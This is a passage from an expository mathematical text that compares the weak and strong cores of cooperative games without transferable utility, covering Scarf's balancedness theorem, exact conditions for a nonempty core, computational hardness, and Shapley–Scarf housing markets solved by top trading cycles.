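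The same is true of any hedonic game in which each group gives each member a fixed payoff. The set $V(S)$ then has a single corner and flat edges, like the quarter-plane. Bhattacharya also mentions voting, such as judges choosing the winner of a gymnastics competition. A majority can choose any winner, but a judge who is delighted with the result cannot transfer any of that utility to another judge.

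One reason theorists often assume non-levelness is that the weak core lacks some convenient properties without it. Several results that characterise the core by axioms use a consistency property named after Davis and Maschler. Roughly, if some players settle for their core payoffs, the payoffs of the others should be in the core of the game that remains. In Bhattacharya's two-player game, where each player can get up to 2 if they cooperate, the outcome $(1,2)$ is in the weak core. If player 2 settles for 2, player 1 can still get up to 2, so a payoff of 1 is not in the core of the remaining one-player game. The strong core outcome $(2,2)$ passes the same test. Bhattacharya gives other axioms, which single out the weak core whether or not the game is non-level.

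The theorem remains true of the games it covers, but his objection limits how many games those are and rules out a general defence of ignoring the difference between the two cores. In matching, dating and voting, assuming non-levelness would remove the feature that made the modeller choose an NTU game.

### The shared-partner game with partial transfers

How much transfer does it take to remove the difference? In the shared-partner game, any positive rate is enough. Suppose that when player 1 or player 3 gives up one unit of payoff to player 2, player 2 receives $e$ units, where $e$ is positive and at most 1. The pairs can then reach

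$$e\,x_1+x_2\le 1+e\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_2+e\,x_3\le 1+e.$$

The point $(1,1)$ is still on each boundary. If player 1 gives up everything, player 2 gets $1+e$. A player without a partner still gets 0, so has nothing to give.

Let $x$ be an outcome in the weak core. One of the rivals has no partner, say player 3, so $x_3=0$ by individual rationality. Suppose that $x_2<1+e$. Player 3 can then offer player 2 a pairing and keep only a sliver of payoff, which brings player 2 as close to $1+e$ as necessary. Both gain, so they strongly block $x$. Player 2 must therefore get $1+e$, and the first inequality leaves nothing for player 1. The same argument with the rivals exchanged leads to the same payoffs, so the only candidate is

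$$(0,\,1+e,\,0).$$

No coalition weakly blocks this point. Player 2 already gets the most possible in either pair if the partner gets at least 0, and neither partner can get more than 0 unless player 2 gets less. Both cores therefore consist of this one point.

| Rate $e$ | Weak core | Strong core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(0,2,0)$ | $(0,2,0)$ |
| 0.5 | $(0,1.5,0)$ | $(0,1.5,0)$ |
| 0.1 | $(0,1.1,0)$ | $(0,1.1,0)$ |
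| 0.01 | $(0,1.01,0)$ | $(0,1.01,0)$ |
| 0 (no transfers) | all $(a,1,0)$ and $(0,1,b)$ with $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 1 | empty |

The top row is the TU game in which the grand coalition and each pair that includes player 2 are worth 2. The inequalities for the TU core give the same answer. Since $x_1+x_2\ge2$ and the total is 2, player 3 gets 0. Since $x_2+x_3\ge2$, player 1 gets 0 as well.

Players 1 and 3 bid against each other for player 2. Player 3 offers player 2 a little for switching, player 1 offers a little more for staying, and the bids rise until neither rival has anything left to offer. At $e=0.1$, the winner gives up a whole unit to give player 2 an extra tenth. Each bid is still worthwhile because the bidder does better by keeping a little than by getting nothing.

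As $e$ falls to zero, the core point tends to $(0,1,0)$, the wasteful outcome in the weak core of the original game. The waste can be interpreted as the result of the bidding war, in which player 1 spends the whole unit on a payment and almost none of it arrives.

(Taken literally, the inequalities also let player 2 pay a partner, who would receive $1/e$ units for each unit given up. The argument never uses such payments. If we forbid them by adding $x_1\le1$ and $x_3\le1$, the core point stays the same, and the pairs' sets shrink to the original quarter-planes as $e$ falls to zero.)

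The limit must be in the weak core. If a coalition could strongly block $(0,1,0)$ in the original game, every member would gain by some margin. For small enough $e$, the coalition could then use the same payoffs to block $(0,1+e,0)$, but no coalition can block that outcome. One of Bhattacharya's axioms for the weak core is a restricted form of this continuity, in which only the grand coalition's set varies. The strong core lacks this property because a weak block can depend on a member who is exactly indifferent. Player 2 is indifferent between $(0,1,0)$ and a pairing without payments, since both give 1, but strictly prefers $1+e$ for every positive $e$.

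Wooders proves that every comprehensive game is close to one with quasi-transferable utility. For any positive distance, she can remove the flat stretches by enlarging each $V(S)$ by less than that distance. The difference between the two cores is still more than a technicality, because even a tiny enlargement can change them a great deal. In the shared-partner game, it replaces an empty strong core with a single point and reduces an L-shaped weak core to a point near the corner of the L.

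The answer also depends on which small correction the modeller makes. Suppose player 1's payments reach player 2 at a rate of 0.2 and player 3's at a rate of 0.1. Player 3 can bid at most 1.1 and player 1 can bid up to 1.2, so player 1 wins. As player 2's payoff rises from 1.1 to 1.2, player 1's falls from 0.5 to 0. If both rates fall towards zero with the first always twice the second, the core tends to the outcomes $(a,1,0)$ with $a$ between 0 and 0.5. When the rates were equal, only $a=0$ remained. To know which outcome a small amount of transferability would select, we would have to know who transfers payoff more efficiently, and the original game doesn't contain that information.

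### Emptiness does not carry over

Allowing transfers gives coalitions new ways to object, which can remove outcomes from the core. It also gives the grand coalition new outcomes to propose, some of which may withstand every objection. Transfers can therefore make a nonempty core empty or an empty core nonempty.

Take three players, any two of whom can pair. A player without a partner gets 0, and the pairs have these fixed payoffs:

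| Pair | Payoffs without transfers | Worth with transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 4 |

Without transfers, the outcome $(2,2,0)$ is in the strong core. Player 3 would like to pair with either of the others, but whoever accepted would drop from 2 to 1. Players 1 and 2 cannot improve on 2 each, and no other outcome available to the grand coalition gives them both as much.

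With full transfers, each pair is worth 4, and so is the grand coalition, since one player is always left without a partner. The core is now empty for the same reason as when three towns shared a waterworks. The three pairs would need 12 in total, but their shares add up to only 8. Ray gives the general condition for a nonempty core when every pair is worth $a$ and a single player nothing. The grand coalition must be worth at least $3a/2$, which here would be 6. The outcome $(2,2,0)$ fails because player 3, who gets 3 from pairing with player 1, can now transfer 1.5 of it to player 1. Both gain, since player 1 ends up with 2.5 and player 3 with 1.5.

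Suppose the members of a pair can transfer payoff to each other at a rate $q$. Player 3 can then raise player 1's payoff from 1 to at most $1+3q$, which exceeds 2 only if $q$ is greater than one third. Up to that rate, $(2,2,0)$ remains in both cores. Even the smallest transfer mattered in the shared-partner game because player 2 was indifferent, but here player 1 would lose a full unit by switching without a transfer.

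Transfers at any positive rate can also empty a core that depends on indifference. In an example from Kovalenkov and Wooders, an odd number of identical players form pairs, and each paired player gets 1, so someone is always left out. The outcome in which everyone else gets 1 is in the weak core, because the player left out can offer a new partner no more than 1. With three players and transfers at a rate $q$, that player can offer either of the others almost $1+q$. To be safe from such offers, both partners must have at least $1+q$, which is more than a pair can provide. The weak core is therefore empty at any positive $q$, as the strong core already was without transfers. This three-player game differs from the shared-partner game, where the smallest transfers filled the strong core, only in that players 1 and 3 can also pair.

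The core can also appear when transfers become possible. In the *cyclic game*, a player without a partner again gets 0, and the pairs have these payoffs:

| Pair | Payoffs without transfers | Worth with transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 9 and 1 | 10 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 and 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 |

Player 1 prefers player 2 as a partner, player 2 prefers player 3, and player 3 prefers player 1. Without transfers, the grand coalition can secure at most $(9,1,0)$, $(0,2,1)$ or $(1,0,2)$. Players 2 and 3 strongly block the first because together they can get 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 0. Players 1 and 3 strongly block the second because they can get 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. Players 1 and 2 strongly block the third because they can get 9 and 1 instead of 1 and 0. The same pairs block any outcome below these three, so the weak core is empty, and therefore so is the strong core.

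With full transfers the grand coalition is worth 10, because players 1 and 2 can earn 10 while player 3 gets 0. The outcome $(5,5,0)$ is in the core, since players 1 and 2 already share the full 10 and a pairing with player 3 is worth only 3. Player 1 has in effect transferred 4 units to player 2 so that player 2 stays. The transfer must be at least 2, because player 3 could offer player 2 all 3 units from their pairing, and at most 6, because player 1 must keep at least 3. The core is therefore the set of vectors $(x_1,10-x_1,0)$ with $x_1$ between 3 and 7.

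Here too, a core can exist without full transferability. At a transfer rate of one half, player 1 can give up 4 units to raise player 2's payoff from 1 to 3, and the outcome is $(5,3,0)$. Player 3 can offer player 2 at most 2.5 and player 1 at most 2, so nobody leaves. The lowest rate at which a core exists is about 0.15. Below that, a transfer large enough to keep player 2 would leave player 1 with less than player 3 could offer.

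Greco and colleagues start with a TU game and add constraints on how coalitions may divide their worth. They prove that any TU core outcome the constraints still allow is in the weak core of the constrained game, because the constraints only remove options from coalitions. By the same reasoning, the outcome is also in the strong core, since a weak block in the constrained game would also be a weak block in the TU game, and a TU core outcome has none. So if forbidding transfers empties the strong core, every outcome in the TU core must have depended on transfers. This happens in the cyclic game, where player 2 gets at least 3 in every TU core outcome but never more than 2 without transfers.

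## When is the weak core nonempty, and why does the proof not reach the strong core?

The three towns that shared a waterworks had an empty core because the pairs' requirements added up to 270. Each town belongs to two of the three pairs, so the towns' shares had to total at least 135, which was more than they had to divide. The same counting, applied to other families of coalitions, gives an exact test for a nonempty core in TU games. In NTU games, it gives a condition that guarantees a nonempty weak core, but the strong core can still be empty.

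### Balanced families

A family $\mathcal B$ of coalitions is *balanced* if we can give each coalition $S$ in it a positive weight $\lambda_S$ so that the weights of the coalitions containing any given player add up to 1:

$$\sum_{S\in\mathcal B,\ S\ni i}\lambda_S=1\quad\text{for every player } i.$$

With three players, the pairs $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ form a balanced family with a weight of one half each, because every player belongs to two of them. *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* interprets balancedness in terms of time. Each player has one unit of time, and a coalition operates only while all its members are present. A family is balanced if the players can use up all their time in its coalitions. In the three-player example, each player spends half their time with each of the other two.

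Any partition of the players is balanced, with a weight of 1 for every part. The family $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$ is not balanced, because player 1 belongs only to the first pair and player 3 only to the second. Both pairs would therefore need a weight of 1, and player 2's weights would sum to 2 instead of 1. The weights in a balanced family may be unequal. Shapley (1972), in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*, gives the example of $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{1,4\}$ with a weight of one third each, together with $\{2,3,4\}$ with a weight of two thirds.

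We need to check only the balanced families that contain no smaller balanced family. For three players, there are five of these besides the grand coalition on its own. One consists of the three single-player coalitions, three consist of a pair and the remaining player, and one consists of the three pairs.

### The theorem for TU games

A TU game is *balanced* if

$$\sum_{S\in\mathcal B}\lambda_S\,v(S)\le v(N)$$

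for every balanced family and its weights. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem, which Olga Bondareva published in 1963 and Shapley in 1967, states that a TU game has a nonempty core if and only if it is balanced.

One direction takes a single line. If $x$ is in the core, every coalition gets at least its worth, so

$$\sum_{S\in\mathcal B}\lambda_S\,v(S)\le\sum_{S\in\mathcal B}\lambda_S\,x(S)=\sum_{i\in N}x_i\sum_{S\in\mathcal B,\ S\ni i}\lambda_S=x(N)=v(N).$$

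The towns fail the test because they save only 120, which is less than half of $90+90+90$, or 135. Mary's partnership passes because it earns 135, which is more than both half the sum for the three pairs, $(90+90+25)/2=102.5$, and the total for the best partition, $90+10=100$.

Bondareva proved the other direction with linear programming duality. The smallest total payoff that would give every coalition smaller than $N$ at least its worth equals the largest weighted sum $\sum\lambda_S v(S)$ over the balanced families of such coalitions. For the towns, both numbers are 135, and giving each town 45 would satisfy every pair. If the largest weighted sum is no more than $v(N)$, then $v(N)$ is enough for such a division, and the players can share anything left over as they like.

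### Scarf's condition for NTU games

In an NTU game a coalition has no single worth to multiply by a weight, so the condition has to refer to payoff vectors. Let $x$ be a payoff vector for all the players, and let us say that $x$ is *within reach* of $S$ if $V(S)$ contains the members' part of $x$. An NTU game is balanced if the following holds for every balanced family $\mathcal B$:

$$\text{if } x \text{ is within reach of every } S \text{ in } \mathcal B,\ \text{ then } x\in V(N).$$

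The weights here only determine which families are balanced. If the family is a partition, the condition follows from superadditivity, because its coalitions could all form at once and $N$ could do whatever they did separately. Balancedness imposes the same condition on balanced families whose coalitions overlap and so could not all form at once.

In *The Core of an N Person Game* (1967), Herbert Scarf proved that every balanced NTU game has a nonempty weak core. Each set $V(S)$ must be nonempty, closed and comprehensive, and the payoff vectors in $V(S)$ that give each member of $S$ at least what they could get alone must form a bounded set. The sets $V(S)$ need not be convex. For TU games, the NTU definition of balancedness agrees with the earlier one.

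Shapley's example of a balanced game is a market in which traders exchange divisible goods and a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. Suppose there are three traders and every pair can secure its members' payoffs in a vector $x$. Trader 1 would then receive one bundle from trading with trader 2 and another from trading with trader 3, both worth at least $x_1$, and likewise for the others. If each trader instead receives half of each of their two bundles, trader $i$ still gets at least $x_i$. This requires half of the three pairs' combined goods. Since each trader is in two pairs, the combined total counts everyone's goods twice, and half of it is exactly what the three traders own. The grand coalition can therefore secure $x$. The same averaging works for any balanced family, with its weights in place of the halves, so all such markets are balanced.

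### The shared-partner game and the cyclic game

The shared-partner game is balanced too, although its players have nothing to average. Suppose every coalition in a balanced family can secure its members' payoffs in $x$. If $N$ is in the family, $x$ is feasible. If it isn't, suppose player 1 gets more than 0 in $x$. Only $\{1,2\}$ can then give player 1 a positive payoff, so players 1 and 2 must spend all their time in that pair. That leaves player 3 alone, with at most 0, so $x$ is at most $(1,1,0)$. By the same argument, if player 3 gets more than 0, $x$ is at most $(0,1,1)$. If neither does, $x$ is at most $(0,1,0)$. The grand coalition can secure each of these three payoff vectors, so $x$ is feasible in every case.

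Scarf's theorem therefore applies, but the strong core is empty, so balancedness does not guarantee a nonempty strong core.

In the cyclic game, each pair can give both its members at least 1, so all three pairs can achieve $(1,1,1)$. The grand coalition cannot, because it always leaves somebody without a partner, so the game is not balanced. Its weak core is empty, as we found by checking the blocks directly. With full transfers, the pairs are worth 10, 3 and 3. Half their sum is 8, which is less than the grand coalition's worth of 10, and the core is nonempty.

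### How the proof works

Shapley's proof of Scarf's theorem turns the search for a core outcome into a problem about colouring a triangle, or a higher-dimensional simplex if there are more than three players. We measure payoffs so that every player can get exactly 0 alone, and choose a number $M$ so large that no coalition can give any member more than $M$ while giving all its members at least 0.

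We start with the triangle whose corners are $(-3M,0,0)$, $(0,-3M,0)$ and $(0,0,-3M)$. From each point of the triangle, we raise all three payoffs at the same rate and stop at the last vector that is still within reach of some coalition. Boundedness ensures that we have to stop, and closedness ensures that there is a last vector. By comprehensiveness, once payoffs are beyond every coalition's reach, they stay beyond it as they rise further.

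No coalition strongly blocks the vector at which we stop, because if some coalition could give all its members more, we could have raised everybody's payoff a little further. This gives us a surface of unblocked vectors, one for each point of the triangle, but most of them may be infeasible for the grand coalition. In the rest of the proof, we look for one that is feasible.

We now colour each point of the triangle with the coalitions that can still provide its stopping vector. There are seven possible colours, and a point may have several. On the edge between the corners of players 1 and 2, only coalitions without player 3 can occur as colours. Player 3 starts at 0 there, and the other two start with a total of $-3M$, so one of them starts at $-1.5M$ or less. That player could get 0 alone, so we raise everybody's payoff by at least $1.5M$ before we stop. Player 3 then has more than $M$,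 which no coalition can provide. In the same way, player 1's corner can have only the colour $\{1\}$.

Shapley's covering theorem states that if closed regions of colour cover the triangle and obey this rule on the edges, then at some point the colours of a balanced family meet. (If only the three single-player colours occur, this reduces to an older theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz, by which all three meet.) To prove it, Shapley cuts the triangle into many small ones and gives each of their vertices one of its colours. A path that starts at a corner of the large triangle then leads from cell to cell. It can neither branch nor return to a cell, so it has to end, and it can end only in a cell whose vertices have the colours of a balanced family. As the cells become smaller, these final cells close in on a point. Since the regions are closed, the point itself has all the colours.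 (One of the lemmas was faulty as Shapley first stated it. Louis Billera noticed the mistake, and Shapley published a correction in 1973.)

Let $x$ be the stopping vector for that point. The coalitions in some balanced family can all reach $x$, so if the game is balanced, the grand coalition can reach it too. Since no coalition strongly blocks $x$, it is then in the weak core.

The proof uses balancedness only in this last step. In the cyclic game, the earlier steps still hold, and the colours of the three pairs meet at the point whose stopping vector is $(1,1,1)$. No coalition strongly blocks that vector, but the grand coalition can't secure it. *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* uses the name *fractional core* for the set of unblocked vectors that every coalition in some balanced family can secure. Every NTU game has at least one such vector, and in the cyclic game $(1,1,1)$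 is the only one.

Bludov gives a short derivation that brings Scarf's theorem closer to linear duality. He describes $V(S)$ by an inequality of the TU kind,

$$x(S)\le r_S(x),$$

except that the right-hand side may depend on the differences between the players' payoffs. To find $r_S(x)$, we raise or lower everybody's payoff equally until $x$ reaches the boundary of $V(S)$, and add up the members' payoffs there. For players 1 and 2 in the shared-partner game, this gives $2-|x_1-x_2|$. The pair has a "worth" of 2 if its members get the same, and the worth falls by one for every unit of difference between them.

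Bludov extends linear duality to such inequalities, again using a covering theorem. This gives a vector $x$ with $x(S)\ge r_S(x)$ for every coalition $S$ and equality for the coalitions of a balanced family. So no coalition can block $x$, and every coalition in the family can attain it. Since the game is balanced, $x$ is again feasible.

### Why the limit can leave the strong core

Both proofs find a vector on the boundary of what coalitions can secure, and where that boundary is flat, a weak block is still possible. For example, if we raise the payoffs $(0.6,0)$ equally in the quarter-plane for players 1 and 2, we have to stop at $(1,0.4)$, because player 1 cannot get more than 1. The pair cannot strongly block this vector, but it can weakly block it with $(1,1)$. If we go on to $(1.01,0.41)$, the pair cannot block in either sense, because it cannot give player 1 as much as 1.01. So a vector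 with a weak block can have vectors with no block arbitrarily close to it.

A limit of vectors that are not strongly blocked cannot itself be strongly blocked. Suppose that a sequence of such vectors converges to $x$, and that some coalition could strongly block $x$ with $y$. Every member would gain by at least some positive amount $\delta$. Once the sequence came within $\delta$ of $x$, the coalition could use $y$ to strongly block its vectors too, a contradiction. If the coalition only weakly blocks $x$, some member may be indifferent between $x$ and $y$. That member may prefer every vector in the sequence to $y$, in which case the coalition cannot use $y$ to block any of them, even weakly.

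The weak core is therefore always closed, while the strong core may not be. Suppose two players each get 0 alone. Together they can divide 2 between them, with at most 1 for player 1, or choose a fixed alternative that gives them $(2,1)$. The outcomes $(0.9,1.1)$, $(0.99,1.01)$, $(0.999,1.001)$ and so on are in the strong core. Their limit is $(1,1)$, which the pair weakly blocks with $(2,1)$.

Scarf's proof also depends on a limit. As *A Path Following Procedure for Finding a Point in the Core* explains, he first finds core points in games where each coalition has finitely many alternatives, then lets these games approximate the original one. The paper's own procedure works directly with the sets $V(S)$, without this approximation. Avoiding the limit still doesn't guarantee a strong core outcome, since the shared-partner game is balanced and has none.

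A condition more demanding than balancedness could guarantee a nonempty strong core only if it behaved differently in the limit. If players 1 and 3 can pay player 2 at a positive rate, however small, the strong core is nonempty. As the rate falls to zero, these games tend to the shared-partner game, whose strong core is empty. Balancedness carries over from a sequence of games to its limit. Any condition that also carries over, and that all these games with payments satisfy, must hold in the shared-partner game as well, so it cannot guarantee a nonempty strong core.

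Stefanescu (2001), in *On the Structure of the Core of Balanced Games*, proves that the strong core is nonempty in any balanced game that is also non-level. But non-levelness makes the two cores equal, so Scarf's theorem already implies this result. There seems to be no general existence theorem for the strong core when non-levelness fails. Existence proofs for such games use the structure of a particular model, as the top trading cycles proof does for the housing market.

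### When an unbalanced game has a core

Balancedness is sufficient for a nonempty weak core but not necessary. Suppose that in a three-player game, players 1 and 2 get 2 each if they pair with each other. If either pairs with player 3 instead, that player gets 1 and player 3 gets 3. The outcome $(2,2,0)$ is in both cores. However, every pair can achieve its members' payoffs in $(1,1,3)$, while the grand coalition can't achieve all three, so the game isn't balanced.

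Billera widened the condition in 1970 by letting the members of a coalition count for different amounts. Each coalition $S$ has a vector $\pi_S$ of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, with positive entries only for members, and a family is $\pi$-balanced if it has positive weights with

$$\sum_{S\in\mathcal B}\lambda_S\,\pi_S=\pi_N.$$

When $\pi$ assigns equal numbers to all members of each coalition, $\pi$-balancedness is ordinary balancedness. Billera proved that a game has a nonempty weak core if, for some $\pi$, every vector that is feasible for all the coalitions in a $\pi$-balanced family is also feasible for $N$.

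This covers the game just described. In a pair that includes player 3, we can give player 3 weight 0.1 and the partner 0.9. We weight the members of every other coalition equally, so each player has weight 1/3 in $\pi_N$. Since the weights $\lambda_S$ add up to 1, pairs can contribute at most 0.1 to the 1/3 required for player 3. Any $\pi$-balanced family without $N$ must therefore include the coalition $\{3\}$, and any vector feasible for every coalition in the family gives player 3 at most 0. Players 1 and 2 can never get more than 2 each, so the vector is at most $(2,2,0)$, which is feasible for $N$.

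Billera also found a game with a core outcome for which no choice of $\pi$ works. Predtetchinski and Herings (2004) work through it in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Non-emptiness of the Core*. Players 1 and 2 can divide a total of 2 between them in any way. The grand coalition can secure at most $(1,1,0)$, and every other coalition can secure at most 0 for each member. The only core outcome is $(1,1,0)$, which is also in the strong core.

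If players 1 and 2 count equally in their pair, then $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$ form a $\pi$-balanced family. The vector $(2,0,0)$ is within reach of both but not of $N$. If player 1 counts for more, the family also needs player 2 alone, and $(2,0,0)$ is still within reach of every coalition in it. If player 2 counts for more, $(0,2,0)$ causes the same trouble. (The game is unusual in that it isn't superadditive, since the grand coalition cannot copy what $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$ do separately.)

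Predtetchinski and Herings solve the problem by letting the numbers depend on the payoff vector. In Billera's game, they give more weight to whichever of players 1 and 2 has the lower payoff. At $(2,0,0)$ this is player 2, so the family must also include a coalition with player 1 but not player 2, which means $\{1\}$ or $\{1,3\}$. Neither can give player 1 more than 0, so at least one coalition in the family cannot achieve $(2,0,0)$. They prove that a game has a nonempty weak core if and only if it is balanced for some rule of this kind that meets certain continuity and convexity requirements. This is the NTU counterpart of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, but it is harder to use as a test. Their proof that the condition is necessary constructs the rule from a core outcome, so it produces a suitable rule only when a core outcome is already known.

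Keiding and Thorlund-Petersen gave an earlier exact condition in 1987, which requires auxiliary games and sequences of approximations. Bonnisseau and Iehlé (2007), in *Payoff-dependent Balancedness and Cores*, independently arrived at an approach close to that of Predtetchinski and Herings, interpreting the numbers in $\pi_S$ as rates at which the members could transfer utility. These rates vary along a curved boundary, so it makes sense for the numbers to vary too. Iehlé (2004), in *Transfer rate rules and core selections in NTU games*, states that the games balanced in this sense are exactly those with a nonempty core. Song, Liu and Cui (2026), in *Non-emptiness of the Fuzzy Core for Exchange Economies with Discontinuous Utility*, use the same idea for markets where a trader's utility may jump.

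The theorem of Bonnisseau and Iehlé also picks out core outcomes with additional properties, such as those in the *partnered core* of Reny and Wooders. There, if player $i$ needs player $j$ to get $i$'s payoff, then $j$ must also need $i$. In the shared-partner game, this leaves only $(0,1,0)$, the wasteful outcome that the bidding war approached as transfers became less efficient. The condition excludes $(a,1,0)$ with $a$ above 0 because player 1 needs player 2, but player 2 could get the same payoff with player 3.

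### The cost of finding a core outcome

Shapley's path leads to an approximate core outcome, but it may be extremely long. Kintali, Poplawski and colleagues (2009) prove in *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems* that finding a weak core outcome of a balanced NTU game is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. Every problem in this class reduces to one about a directed graph in which each node has at most one edge in and one edge out. Given one end of a path, we have to find another end, of that path or any other. Another end must exist, and we can quickly compute the next node from any node, but the graph may have exponentially many nodes. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a non-cooperative game is also PPAD-complete.

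Kintali and colleagues show that unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time, no method can even approximate a core outcome in time polynomial in both the size of the game and the precision required. In TU games, by contrast, linear programming finds a core outcome in polynomial time when one exists.

Even checking a proposed outcome can be hard. Martínez Mori and Toriello (2026), in *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities*, study players who pool resources to provide public goods, such as riders whose fares pay for bus lines. If two riders downtown could run a frequent short line on their own fares, they may block a plan that spends everything on a long line to the suburbs. One blocking coalition is enough to reject a plan, but accepting it requires ruling out all $2^n-1$ coalitions of the $n$ players. Martínez Mori and Toriello prove that deciding whether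 an outcome is in the weak core of such a game is co-NP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. The corresponding problem for TU games is also co-NP-complete, so the difficulty here does not come from the lack of transfers.

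## How do the two cores come apart in the housing market?

Finding a weak core outcome can take impractically long in a general NTU game. A quick procedure always finds one in the *housing market*, a model of trade without money that Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf introduced in 1974. If no agent is indifferent between two objects, that outcome is also the only one in the strong core. Otherwise, the strong core may be empty.

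### Trade without money

Each of $n$ agents owns one indivisible object, such as a house, and has no use for more than one. Agents care only about the object they end up with, and they rank all the objects, including their own, possibly with ties. An allocation gives every agent one object. If agents 1, 2 and 3 own $a$, $b$ and $c$, then in the allocation $(b,a,c)$ agents 1 and 2 swap objects and agent 3 keeps $c$.

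The members of a coalition can redistribute among themselves only the objects they brought to the market, not the ones the allocation would give them. This distinction matters if agents can trade again afterwards. The coalition strongly blocks an allocation if it can redistribute its objects so that every member gets one they prefer to what the allocation gives them. It weakly blocks the allocation if at least one member can get a preferred object and no member gets a worse one.

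To turn the market into an NTU game, we give each agent a number for every object, higher for objects the agent prefers. These numbers record only the agent's ranking. $V(S)$ then contains every payoff vector that the members of $S$ can reach or exceed by reallocating their objects among themselves. Since the literature compares allocations, not payoff vectors, the wasteful vectors that free disposal adds to $V(S)$ don't appear here.

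The shared-partner game, one of Zhang's examples, is a housing market of this kind. Player 2 owns $b$, and players 1 and 3 own $a$ and $c$. Players 1 and 3 like $b$ best and are indifferent between $a$ and $c$. Player 2 is also indifferent between $a$ and $c$, but prefers either to $b$. If we count a favourite object as 1 and anything else as 0, a swap with player 2 gives both traders 1. A three-way trade does no better than a swap, because only one player can have $b$.

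*Shapley–Scarf Housing Markets* (Biró, Klijn and colleagues, 2023) reports that Shapley and Scarf proved in two ways that the weak core is never empty. One proof shows that the game is balanced, so Scarf's theorem applies. Suppose every coalition in a balanced family can give its members at least their payoffs in a vector $x$. We make a table with a row for each agent and a column for each object. Whenever a coalition $S$ gives object $h$ to agent $i$, we add its weight $\lambda_S$ to the entry in row $i$ and column $h$.

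Each row adds up to 1 because the weights of the coalitions containing any given agent add up to 1. Each column adds up to 1 because the weights of the coalitions containing the object's owner do too. Garrett Birkhoff proved that any such table is a weighted average of allocations. Each of these allocations gives agent $i$ an object that some coalition in the family gave to $i$, so the object is worth at least $x_i$ to $i$. The grand coalition can therefore secure $x$.

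### Top trading cycles

The other proof constructs a weak core allocation, using a procedure that Shapley and Scarf credited to David Gale. Every agent points to the owner of their favourite object, who may be themselves. There are finitely many agents and each points to somebody, so following the arrows eventually leads back to an agent already visited, which means there is at least one cycle. Each agent in a cycle takes their favourite object and leaves. Everyone else then points to the owner of their favourite among the remaining objects, and the process repeats until nobody is left.

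Here is a market with five agents, adapted from Alcalde-Unzu and Molis (2010), in *Exchange of indivisible goods and indifferences*. (In their version, agent 3 is indifferent between $d$ and $e$.)

| Agent | Owns | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a$ | $b, a, c, d, e$ |
| 2 | $b$ | $c, b, a, d, e$ |
| 3 | $c$ | $e, d, c, a, b$ |
| 4 | $d$ | $a, e, d, b, c$ |
| 5 | $e$ | $b, d, e, a, c$ |

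Agent 2 points to agent 3, agent 3 to agent 5, and agent 5 back to agent 2. They leave with $c$, $e$ and $b$ respectively. Agent 1 had been pointing to agent 2, but $b$ is gone, and agent 1 prefers $a$ to $d$, the only other object left. So agent 1 points to themselves and leaves with $a$. Agent 4 wanted $a$ most and $e$ next, but has to keep $d$. The outcome is $(a,c,e,d,b)$.

No coalition can strongly block the outcome of this procedure. In any coalition, some member left the market no later than any other member. At that moment all the coalition's objects were still in the market, and this member took a favourite from everything that was there, so the coalition cannot make them better off.

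The weak core usually contains other allocations too. In the five-agent market there are 120 allocations, but only six of them give everyone something at least as good as their own object. Agents 2, 3 and 5 strongly block two of those six, namely no trade at all and the swap between agents 4 and 5, because all three would gain by trading in their cycle. The other four make up the weak core:

| Allocation | Agents who get their favourite | Does $\{2,3,5\}$ weakly block it? |
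|---|---|---|
| $(a,c,e,d,b)$ | 2, 3, 5 | no |
| $(b,c,e,a,d)$ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | yes, agent 5 gains |
| $(a,c,d,e,b)$ | 2, 5 | yes, agent 3 gains |
| $(b,c,d,a,e)$ | 1, 2, 4 | yes, agents 3 and 5 gain |

The allocation $(b,c,e,a,d)$ is Pareto efficient and gives four of the five agents their first choice. It is outside the strong core because agent 5, who owns the object that agent 3 wants, could do better by trading with agents 2 and 3. Agent 5 would get $b$, and the other two would receive the same objects as before. An organiser who wanted to give as many agents as possible their first choice would still prefer this allocation to the outcome of top trading cycles, which does so for only three.

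### Without ties, the strong core is a single allocation

A market with three agents shows the difference between the cores on a smaller scale. Agents 1, 2 and 3 own objects $a$, $b$ and $c$, respectively. Agent 1 ranks the objects $c, b, a$, agent 2 ranks them $a, b, c$, and agent 3 ranks them $b, c, a$. There are six allocations to check.

| Allocation | A strong block | A weak block |
|---|---|---|
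| $(a,b,c)$ | 1 and 2 swap | 1 and 2 swap |
| $(b,a,c)$ | none | all three trade to $(c,a,b)$ |
| $(c,a,b)$ | none | none |
| $(a,c,b)$ | 2 keeps $b$ | 2 keeps $b$ |
| $(b,c,a)$ | 2 keeps $b$ | 2 keeps $b$ |
| $(c,b,a)$ | 3 keeps $c$ | 3 keeps $c$ |

The weak core consists of $(b,a,c)$ and $(c,a,b)$, and the strong core of $(c,a,b)$ alone. (Zhang's text also lists $(a,c,b)$ in the weak core, but agent 2 would get $c$ there, which they rank below their own $b$.)

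At $(b,a,c)$, agents 1 and 3 would both gain from moving to $(c,a,b)$. Roth and Postlewaite explain that they can't do this without agent 2, because agent 3 would need $b$, which agent 2 owns. Agent 2 gets $a$ in both allocations, so it is indifferent between them even though the rankings have no ties.

Roth and Postlewaite proved that when no agent is indifferent between objects, the strong core contains exactly one allocation, which is also the market's only competitive allocation. An allocation is *competitive* if we can price the objects so that every agent gets the best object they could buy by selling their own. Nobody pays anything, since the prices only describe which trades are possible.

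The outcome of top trading cycles is competitive. We give all the objects in a cycle the same price, and set lower prices for cycles that leave later. Each agent can then afford any object that was still in the market when they left, and they took their favourite of these. In the five-agent market, we could price $b$, $c$ and $e$ at 3, $a$ at 2 and $d$ at 1. Agent 1 would like $b$ but can't afford it.

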